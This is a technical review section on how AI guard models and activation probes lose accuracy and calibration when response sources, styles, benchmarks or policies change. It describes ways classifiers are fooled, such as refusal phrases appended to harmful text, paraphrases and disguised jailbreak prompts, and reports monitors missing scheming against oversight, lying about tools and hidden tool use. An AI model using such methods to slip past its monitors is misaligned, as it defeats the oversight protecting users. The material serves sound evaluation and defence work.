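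The subsets are small, which inflates ECE. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier gave 60 verdicts, 15 in each of four bins with confidence around 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 8%. Differences of a few points between sources therefore mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 10.5% and 49.4%. The subsets also differ in size, so they can't contain exactly the same prompts, and some of the variation may come from the requests or the attacks.

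Pooling the sources can hide calibration errors. WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole validation set but averaged 19.8% over the ten subsets. For the Permissive version of Aegis, the figures were 12.1% and 27.6%. Small samples account for part of the difference. The rest could be because a guard model's overconfidence on one source cancels its underconfidence on another when the two are pooled.

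### Prevalence before style

Llama Guard has its lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses, but also its lowest ECE. F1 does not count safe responses that are correctly passed, so it can be low even when nearly every verdict is right. Suppose only six of Llama 2's 69 responses are harmful, and Llama Guard catches two of them and raises one false alarm. Its F1 is 4/9, or 44.4%, as in the table, yet 64 of its 69 verdicts (93%) are correct. High confidence is then mostly justified, so ECE is low.

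The study doesn't report how many responses from each source were harmful, but the F1 scores limit the possible numbers. On Llama 2, all nine guard models' scores are consistent with six harmful responses, though larger numbers would also fit. On Solar, a classifier from HarmBench's developers had an F1 of 90.6. With 45 responses, a score that rounds to 90.6 is possible only if the classifier correctly flagged at least 24 as harmful, so more than half of Solar's responses were harmful.

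The same arithmetic shows that Llama Guard got either 22 or 27 of Solar's 45 responses wrong. A classifier that is right about half the time at best, and nearly always confident, will have an ECE near 50%. Yet Llama Guard must have caught at least 37% of Solar's harmful responses, compared with 33% of Llama 2's if Llama 2 gave six. It may have been no worse at recognising harm in Solar's responses, but more of them were harmful, so there were more for it to miss.

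A rise in the share of harmful responses can widen the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, even if the style of the responses stays the same. For example, a hypothetical classifier flags 40% of harmful responses, correctly labels 98% of safe ones, and always has a confidence of 97%. If 9% of responses are harmful, its accuracy is 92.8%, about four points below its confidence. If 70% are harmful, its accuracy is 57.4%, about 40 points below.

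Aegis Defensive is a useful check because, unlike Llama Guard, it tends to flag too much. If the prevalence of harm drives the results, Aegis Defensive should do worst where harm is rare and best where it is common. Consistent with this, its ECE is highest on Llama 2's responses and lowest on Solar's, the reverse of Llama Guard's. A response style that was hard to classify would be more likely to raise the ECE of both classifiers.

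However, the prevalence of harmful responses doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration. WildGuard's ECE is similar on Llama 2 and Solar, though the two probably differ greatly in how often their responses are harmful. WildGuard is worst calibrated on Koala's responses, as are three of the other eight guard models. Koala's responses may have an unfamiliar style or more borderline content, or Koala may have faced harder attacks. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

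### Verdicts that follow the prompt

Switching to a different response model affects a classifier less if its score depends mainly on the prompt, but this doesn't help when the correct label depends on the response. If a company replaces a model that refuses harmful requests with one that complies, such a classifier's scores will barely change even though a larger share of the responses are harmful.

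When Liu and colleagues ran their blank-response test on later versions of Llama Guard, the verdicts depended even more on the prompt.

| Guard model | Average probability of "safe" after a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% | 33.1 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% | 41.5 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% | 46.5 points |

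This may help explain why the first Llama Guard missed so many harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. When it classified the prompts alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 69.3%, which suggests it confidently called many of them safe. If a disguised prompt looks harmless and the classifier relies on the prompt to judge the response, the disguise will also make a harmful response look safe.

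Guard models also favor one label even when they have no text to classify. With both the prompt and the response blank, Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 73.1% and Aegis Defensive gave it 29.4%. This fits the opposite errors they make across sources.

A classifier may rely on the prompt only when the response is blank, so the test doesn't show how much weight the classifier gives the prompt when the response is a full page of text.

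### The same content in another style

To isolate the effect of style, researchers need to change how a response is written without changing how harmful it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three ordinary styles. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases.

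The least favourable style raised the share of harmful responses missed from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but raised more false alarms. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers. There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's rise amounts to five responses, but the rises for HarmBench's classifier and ShieldGemma are harder to attribute to chance. Prevalence, content and policy stayed the same, so this is much better evidence for an effect of style than the comparison of ten response models.

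Rewording a response can change a guard model's verdict even when the style stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report that a guard model gave two differently worded refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. They then generated paraphrases of many responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Across six guard models, this happened for less than 1% of responses that the model had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A language model checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but its precision on a standard test was just over 90%, so a few of the changed verdicts may be correct.

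The same researchers trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, without any new human labels. Verdicts changed less often, and ECE fell by up to 40%. The results were mixed for styles absent from training, though the researchers conclude that the improvement carries over. The larger Llama Guard 3 changed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts (37%, down from 58%) but more of its confident "safe" ones (10%, up from 6%).

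### Refusals as a shortcut

Training data can teach a classifier to rely on refusal style. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models. In WildGuard's training data, 10,651 responses to harmful prompts contain a refusal, and all are labelled "harmless". In the other dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". This imbalance arises because developers often get their harmless responses from well-behaved models, which refuse, and their harmful ones from models without safety training, which don't.

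A classifier can score well on such data by treating any refusal as a sign of safety, but this fails when a response contains both a refusal and harmful content. The researchers added short refusal phrases to harmful responses and counted how often at least one of three refusal phrases changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "harmless". They did the same with three neutral phrases for comparison.

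| Guard model | Verdicts lost with a refusal phrase | Verdicts lost with a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The first three guard models were trained on the two unbalanced datasets. The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis 2, an NVIDIA dataset whose builders added many kinds of safe responses, including explanations and offers of other help. The two groups differ in more than their training data, so the comparison can't prove that this variety caused the difference in results, but the results are what one would expect if it did.

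This matters when the response source changes, even if nobody is trying to fool the classifier. A new model that often starts by declining and then partly complies will produce the combination that the training data lacked. WildGuard would miss more harm, and its wrong verdicts could look as confident as those for real refusals.

### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares response sources on a larger scale. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, either directly or with one of four attacks. People labelled 6,642 of the responses, and four automated judges, including Aegis and Llama Guard 3, classified the same responses. To measure accuracy, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, which left 2,746 responses and meant that random guessing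 would be 50% accurate.

The judges did little better. On requests sent without an attack, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Each combination of model and attack averages about 137 responses, so this 13-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Overall, smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge than larger models'. The attack that made responses hardest to judge also varied by model, so the effects of attack and response source interact.

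A better threshold wouldn't have made the judges reliable. For one judge, JailJudge, on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, ranged from 0.48 for an attack refined using a judge's feedback to 0.64 for the same attack without the feedback. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

These figures don't describe ordinary traffic, because of how the researchers chose what to label. They first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and sent only the responses that it flagged as harmful to human annotators. Most attacks fail, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. But the choice has two consequences:

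- Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit can't show how much harm it missed.
- Every harmless response in the sample had already fooled one judge, so the sample is unusually hard for the others.

Testing a judge only on responses that some judge flagged can greatly lower its AUROC. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.6 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses that passed this filter. If we add back 900 plain refusals, all of which the judge scores below every harmful response, its AUROC becomes (900 × 1 + 50 × 0.6) / 950, or 0.98. Both figures are correct. The lower one matters to a researcher who counts successful attacks, because each success is a response that some judge flagged, while the higher one is closer to what a company would see if it screened everything.

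The paper's figures for the annotators' ratings are also inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are swapped, not the counts. The paper states that each higher rating on the annotators' five-point scale was rarer than the one below, so the top three ratings, which count as harmful, can make up at most 60% of the total. More than three-quarters of StrongREJECT's alarms were therefore false.

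Errors this large can reverse a comparison. One attack in the audit generates up to 10,000 responses to a single request, which creates many chances for a false positive. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's labels, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in policy. A judge that doesn't use the annotators' rule about intent to comply could apply its own rules perfectly and still lose accuracy here.

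### Eight models, the same queries

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) came closer than the ten-model comparison or the audit to giving every source the same prompts and keeping all the answers. The researchers sent 6,795 harmful queries to eight models and collected 54,179 responses, leaving out only the few queries that were too long for a given model. Five guard models then judged the responses: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose OpenAI models given Llama Guard's instructions.

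Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's query before answering. The researchers showed each guard model the same response twice, once with the plain query and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the query. The study counts a flip when the verdict changes, so a flip isn't a difference between two response sources. Because the passages don't alter the response, the verdict should stay the same.

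Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15% depending on the guard model. The researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. If that sample is typical, the passages lowered accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the response, and the ranking of those models differed between guards. Responses from Google's Gemma-7B had the lowest flip rate under Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 but the highest under the smaller OpenAI model. A company therefore can't assume that a response model that works well with one guard will work well with another.

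Flip rates can be calculated without correct labels, which is why the study could cover so many responses. Without those labels, though, they can't show which source's responses a guard model classifies most accurately. For example, a guard model that called every response safe would have a flip rate of zero but miss every unsafe response.

### Do varied training sources help?

Liu and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that a classifier trained on one model's responses may pick up features that hold only for that model. Aegis was trained on responses from a Mistral model and the Llama Guard models on responses from Meta's own Llama models, while WildGuard and HarmBench's two classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models. The table below shows each group's average results over the ten response models. It omits a ninth guard model, which the explanation doesn't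 cover.

| Training responses | Guard models | Average ECE | Highest minus lowest ECE | Highest minus lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model or family | 5 | 28.7% | 25.9 points | 37.7 points |
| A wider range | 3 | 19.5% | 25.2 points | 21.3 points |

The guard models with more varied training were better calibrated on average, and their F1 varied less across response sources. But their ECE varied as much across sources as the other models' did, and it should have varied less if varied training made a classifier robust to a change of source. The narrower range in F1 is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because these models were more accurate overall and their F1 had less room to vary.

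The comparison also favours the varied group, because the test responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate a classifier during fine-tuning. This gave two of the group's three models an advantage. On the responses in WildGuard's own test set, one of those two had an ECE of 52.5%, the worst of any guard model. The single-family models didn't do reliably well on familiar text either. For example, Llama Guard 3's ECE on Llama 2's responses was 27.4%, almost exactly its average.

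The kinds of response in the training data may matter more than the number of models that wrote them. The safe responses that NVIDIA added to Aegis 2 all came from one model, Gemma-2-27B, but they covered many ways of declining or redirecting a request. The guard models that were trained on them were the least affected by refusal phrases.

Work on probes supports the same conclusion. Probes read a model's internal activations, and developers usually train them on conversations that other models wrote, because real examples of harm are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, had four language models write training conversations for three kinds of probe, covering high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions, respectively. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 separate sets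 of conversations.

The detection target and the test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in how many examples the probe needed. The model that wrote the examples, the model whose activations the probe read, and the level of detail in the writing instructions together explained less than 10%. Changing the model that wrote the examples also made almost no difference to the AUROC a probe eventually reached.

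The value of variety depended on the task. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others.

| What the probe detects | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Training on many kinds of conversation therefore helps a probe for harmful replies, though less than it helps a probe for instruction-following. The drop between the two columns is a reason not to test a probe only on text from the model that wrote its training data. The study measured ranking but not calibration, and it didn't compare text from one model with a mixture from several.

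None of these studies trained otherwise identical classifiers on one source and on several, then tested both on a source that neither had seen. The evidence so far for training on varied sources comes from comparisons between classifiers that also differ in size, policy and training method.

Training a probe on varied text also can't protect it from every change of source. Updating the monitored model changes both its responses and the activations that the probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, but often failed after fine-tuning. The activations usually still contained the relevant information, but the old probe no longer read it correctly, and its output gave no sign of the failure. A guard model that reads only text doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations,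 so an update to the chatbot affects it only by changing the text it receives.

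## A different benchmark

A lower score on a new benchmark has more possible causes than a lower score after a model update, because the prompts, responses and labels usually all change at once.

### What goes into a benchmark

To build a benchmark for response classification, researchers collect prompts, have models answer them, filter the results, and ask annotators to label what remains according to a guideline. The choices at each step vary widely among the test sets that Liu and colleagues used.

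| Test set | Where the prompts come from | Who wrote the responses | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Users of an online chatbot demo | – | 13% |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | Passages from the web | – | 31% |
| XSTest | Prompts written so that safe ones sound like unsafe ones | – | 44% |
| Aegis | HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot conversations | – | 65% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Harmful requests written by hand | – | 100% |
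| HarmBench prompts | Requests meant to elicit harmful output | – | 100% |
| BeaverTails | Adapted from HH-RLHF and another set | Alpaca-7B | 55% |
| SafeRLHF | Same prompts as BeaverTails | Three Alpaca models | 50% |
| WildGuard's test set, responses | Synthetic, real and annotator-written | Many models | 17% |

A dash means that the researchers used only the prompts.

BeaverTails and SafeRLHF share their prompts, but every guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores 15 to 26 F1 points lower on SafeRLHF. New prompts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason. But SafeRLHF includes responses from two more models and uses 19 harm categories instead of 14. The drop could come from a response-source shift, a policy shift or both, and F1 alone isn't enough to tell which.

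### Calibration from one benchmark to the next

Liu and colleagues measured ECE on seven sets of prompts. The table shows ECE in percent for four guard models, with the sets ordered by prevalence.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI | WildGuard | XSTest | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 11.0 | 9.0 | 28.6 | 20.5 | 29.6 | 32.6 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.5 | 13.9 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
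| Aegis Defensive | 20.5 | 30.2 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 50.5 |
| WildGuard | 19.8 | 33.8 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

Llama Guard is better calibrated than WildGuard on OpenAI's dataset, with an ECE of 9.0% against 33.8%, but worse on HarmBench's prompts, with 68.1% against 6.3%. A calibration ranking from either benchmark would therefore be wrong for the other.

Much of the reversal comes from computing ECE on a set like HarmBench's, where every prompt is harmful. Only "unsafe" verdicts are then correct, so accuracy equals recall. If a guard model is almost certain of every verdict, its ECE is roughly the share of prompts it misses. Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% therefore suggests that it confidently passed about two-thirds of the prompts, and WildGuard's 6.3% suggests that it caught nearly all of them.

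Neither figure measures false alarms. A classifier that labeled every text unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on HarmBench's prompts. It would also have an F1 of 100, because precision can't fall below 100% when there is nothing safe to flag.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments came close to producing such a program. They tried a correction that measures a guard model's bias on a blank prompt and then divides it out. WildGuard rates a blank prompt as 99.5% likely to be safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 99.5/0.5, or 199, which raises an unsafe score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench's prompts fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, which looks like almost perfect calibration, but its ECE on OpenAI's dataset rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

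Prevalence can't explain every difference in the table. The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are all harmful, yet Aegis Defensive has an ECE of 9.7% on SimpleSafetyTests and 50.5% on HarmBench's prompts. SimpleSafetyTests covers suicide, violence, illegal goods, fraud and child abuse, which are close to the categories in Aegis's policy. HarmBench's prompts include copyright violations and misinformation, which Aegis's policy doesn't name, although it has a category for "other" harms. Some of the apparent calibration error may therefore come from Aegis correctly applying a policy that differs from HarmBench's.

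### Strict and loose readings of the same verdicts

Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", offers a way to estimate how much benchmarks' policies differ. A user can count controversial content as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading) without changing the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 under both readings for the largest version.

| Reading | ToxicChat | OpenAI | Aegis | WildGuard |
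|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 85.6 |

Changing the reading raises F1 by 12.5 points on OpenAI's dataset and lowers it by 15.4 points on Aegis. The Qwen team concludes that Aegis has a stricter policy than OpenAI's dataset. It adds that WildGuard suits Aegis but is too restrictive for OpenAI's dataset, which is consistent with WildGuard's ECE of 12.0% on Aegis and 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset.

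However, a difference in how common unsafe prompts are could produce the same reversal. The loose reading does better on the two sets with the fewest unsafe prompts. Where unsafe prompts are rare, most borderline prompts will be safe even if every annotator follows the same policy.

The published scores are enough to check this. F1 is twice the number of unsafe prompts caught, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are unsafe. Aegis has 233 unsafe prompts. The share of controversial prompts labelled unsafe is lowest if the loose reading flags no safe prompts and the strict reading misses no unsafe ones. In that case the loose reading flags 143 prompts and the strict reading flags 277. The difference is 134 controversial prompts, of which 90 are unsafe, so the share is at least 67%. By the same reasoning, at most 26% of the controversial prompts in OpenAI's dataset are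 unsafe.

If prevalence were the only difference between the two sets, the odds that a controversial prompt is unsafe would be 4.1 times as high on Aegis. They are at least 5.9 times as high, and probably much higher, because neither reading is likely to be as free of errors as these limits assume. Prevalence therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

A difference in policy is the most natural explanation, but the way the Qwen team created the label allows others. The team trained pairs of models on data with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and marked an item as controversial when the models disagreed. The label therefore identifies content near a model's decision boundary, which can be there because its wording is unclear or because policies differ. The borderline prompts in Aegis may also be more harmful than those in OpenAI's dataset.

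The choice of reading also affects published rankings. Qwen3Guard's average F1 of 90.0 over seven sets of prompts uses whichever reading scores higher on each set. With a single reading for all seven, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. An operator has to choose one reading before seeing the labels, so the lower figures are more realistic.

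Labels seem to vary less between benchmarks for responses than for prompts. Picking the better reading for each set of responses raises the average by only 0.3 points over the strict reading. The Qwen team suggests that some builders allow borderline prompts because they trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop such prompts at the outset, a disagreement that no longer matters once the chatbot has answered.

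### Leaving one dataset out

Developers often train and test a classifier on the same collection of datasets. In five-fold cross-validation, they mix all the data, split it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. No test item appears in the training data, but other items from the same dataset do.

A stricter method is leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which developers train on every dataset except one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared the two methods on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The task was to detect prompt attacks, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or email that an AI agent reads). The classifiers were probes on a language model's activations rather than guard models.

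For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with one dataset left out. Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models, and the gap ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for the smallest Qwen model. Results for a single dataset could vary much more. A probe on Llama that was not trained on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections, detected 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

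Part of the AUROC gap may come from how the scores are combined. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so they have no AUROC of their own, and Fomin pools the scores from all of them. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the scores for each dataset come from a different probe. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe works well.

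Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem, and it also falls. A probe trained on some of the ordinary business emails in the Enron dataset wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest, while one trained on none of them wrongly flagged 17.4%. Across the six datasets with an official test set, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets. If every Enron email in the training data is benign, the probe can predict the label from an email's layout alone. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time, so the information a probe would need is easy to find.

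To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Let w_j be the weight that a probe gives to feature j after training on every dataset, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature had a retention of 3%, so leaving out a single dataset removed almost all its weight. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

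Shortcuts may not be the main cause of the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features, the pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts offer less scope for recognising the dataset, but five of them still had an average gap of 12.5 points. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack from training. For example, Mosscap consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and few of the other datasets contain anything similar.

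Fomin tried seven remedies, including training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from, reweighting examples, balancing the classes and deleting shortcut features. None changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result by more than two points.

The most informative failure was an attempt to delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting them lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, with a 21-point gain on one dataset of malicious emails and a 34-point loss on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions barely changed overall accuracy. The information that identifies a dataset evidently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove one and keep the other.

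### Datasets with a common origin

Other researchers have found a much smaller gap. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* introduces PolicyGuardBench, which has about 60,000 pairs across five domains, each containing a policy and a record of a web agent's actions. On a domain left out of training, the guard model described earlier lost only 2 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

However, the domains have much in common. Two of them are an online shop and its administration pages. One agent produced all 733 records of actions in one simulated environment, GPT-4o drafted the policies, and a single OpenAI model supplied most of the labels after learning from human examples. A guard model that had learned how GPT-4o phrases rules, or how the labelling model resolves doubtful cases, could use that knowledge in all five domains. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the real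 gap when datasets share a methodology.

The labels give some support to this explanation. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they matched the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time. On familiar domains, the guard model matched those labels 93% of the time. It may have learned some of the labelling model's tendencies as well as the task, though the human figure is uncertain by about 3.5 points because so few pairs were relabelled.

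Results on other teams' benchmarks suggest the same. Pham and colleagues measured the same guard model's F1 at 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench, 72.0 on DynaBench and 7.1 on ATBench, which contains longer records of agents using tools. These drops are far larger than the gap of two or three points between domains, but they don't prove that shared data generation explains that small gap, because the task changes too. ATBench, for instance, tests whether an agent behaved unsafely, not whether it broke a given rule.

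A benchmark's format can also matter. Pham and colleagues started from the smallest Qwen3Guard, whose ECE was between 2% and 9% on eight standard sets of prompts and responses but between 40% and 49% on PolicyGuardBench, DynaBench and ATBench. They trained it on 1,000 safety cases, most presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. ECE on the three benchmarks fell to between 6% and 10%, and average F1 rose by 45 points. The training data contained no custom policies, so much of the gain on the two policy benchmarks probably came from familiarity with long, structured inputs and from a training loss that penalised misplaced confidence.

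Adding policies to the training data had a much narrower effect, clearly helping on only one benchmark, PolicyGuardBench. The added policies came from that benchmark's own training data, so Pham and colleagues expected the gain. If they had reported only PolicyGuardBench, readers might have concluded that the model had become better at following policies in general.

### Public prompts and new ones

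A guard model may also do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the same items or close copies, a problem called contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination may explain the gap but notes that the study can't prove it.

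The two sets have very different proportions of harmful prompts. About 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful (62%), compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%). A program that flagged everything would therefore score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one. A guard model that rarely flags anything would do much worse on the new set even if it recognised harm equally well in both.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined. Because only ten of the new prompts are benign, this figure narrows down how many harmful prompts the model could have caught in each set.

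| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

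Llama Guard 3 catches about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its 26-point fall in accuracy comes from the different mix of harmful and safe prompts. But Qwen3Guard's recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, falls by more than 50 points. Chance can't explain a fall that large, because the margin of error with 135 prompts is about eight points.

Young recommends judging guard models by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.2 ranks first on that measure. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so it had less accuracy to lose than Qwen3Guard, and its small drop doesn't make it a good classifier.

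Contamination could explain the fall in Qwen3Guard's recall, because the public datasets were available before its release. But the new prompts are also harder. A typical prompt in the public datasets asks openly for malware, while many of the new ones present a request as business or academic research. On average, the ten guard models missed 87% of the harmful prompts framed as business requests, but at most 24% of those in any category of JailbreakBench, one of the public datasets.

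Qwen3Guard's training could make it weak on such prompts even without contamination. For each type of harm, the Qwen team generated training prompts around keywords, such as "TNT" and "C4" for explosives. A model trained this way may rely too much on explicit words, which Young's new prompts mostly avoid.

Some of the new prompts may be harmful only under Young's guideline. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). Many policies would allow this question, so a guard model that follows one of them would be right to pass it. Young's annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the guideline consistently.

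Researchers could detect contamination more easily by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, its result on Young's set would have to come from the disguise or the labels. If its recall fell sharply, contamination would be much more likely.

### Failures that are known to be new

Outsiders rarely know everything in a commercial guard model's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own guard models. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes about 85,000 labelled conversations for training and seven test sets, each with a kind of failure absent from the training data.

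Four of the test sets have unfamiliar prompts, while the other three have prompts like those in training but responses that fail in a new way. The researchers used a language model to search samples of the training data for each type of failure. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. Many of these failures probably did appear in the base models' pretraining data, the huge amounts of text used in an earlier stage of training, but without any indication that they counted as unsafe.

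The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught by a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with two detectors of unusual text.

| Test set | What is unfamiliar | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Nothing | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts | 46.3% | 70.0% |
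| Lying about missing or failed tools | Prompts | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | Prompts | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Prompts | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming against oversight | Responses | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | Responses | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | Responses | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.8% for the guard model alone, but that figure includes the familiar test set. Over the seven new kinds of failure, the average is 31.3%. The guard model caught 57% of failures on average where only the responses were unfamiliar, and 12% where the prompts were unfamiliar. The two groups contain different kinds of failure, so this doesn't show that unfamiliar prompts are harder in general.

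Contamination can't have inflated these results, because the failures were absent from the labelled training data. Some of the loss may come from a policy shift. The guard model learned what "unsafe" means from conversations that the researchers had sorted by how harmful the responses were, but the benchmark applied the word to flattery and insecure code, which no training example had labelled as violations.

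The two detectors measure how unusual a conversation is. One uses a language model trained on safe conversations and checks how poorly it predicts the text. The other checks how far the guard model's activations lie from those for safe training conversations. The researchers add the result to the guard model's score:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{guard}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{unusual}}$$

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harm, so they did not use the new failures to choose it. Average recall over the seven test sets rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

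An unusual conversation can also be harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4% when combined with the activation detector. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering average recall on unsafe conversations. An operator can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples, but only after someone has noticed it and confirmed that the conversations are safe.

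Feng and colleagues tested whether training a guard model on more kinds of failure helps it recognise new ones. They added six of the seven test sets to the training data and measured recall on the seventh. Recall often rose, but some of the failures resemble each other, so a single related set could have been responsible. They therefore also trained separate guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. For hidden tool use and scheming, the model trained on all six sets did much better than the separate models combined. On most of the other test sets it did about the same, which suggests that its gains there came from individual similar examples rather than from variety itself.

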